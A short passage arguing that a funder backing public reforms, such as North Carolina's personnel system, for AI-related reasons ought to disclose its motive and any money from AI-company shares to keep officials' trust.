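A funder can choose reforms for their AI benefits without putting AI in their names. North Carolina's legislators, for instance, wanted a better personnel system for their own reasons and don't need to share a donor's views about AI to pass one. But the funder should say publicly what it is paying for and why, especially if its money comes from AI companies' shares. If officials discovered the motive later, they might wonder what else the funder had hidden, and the reform could lose supporters who would have accepted the money had they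 known the motive from the start.
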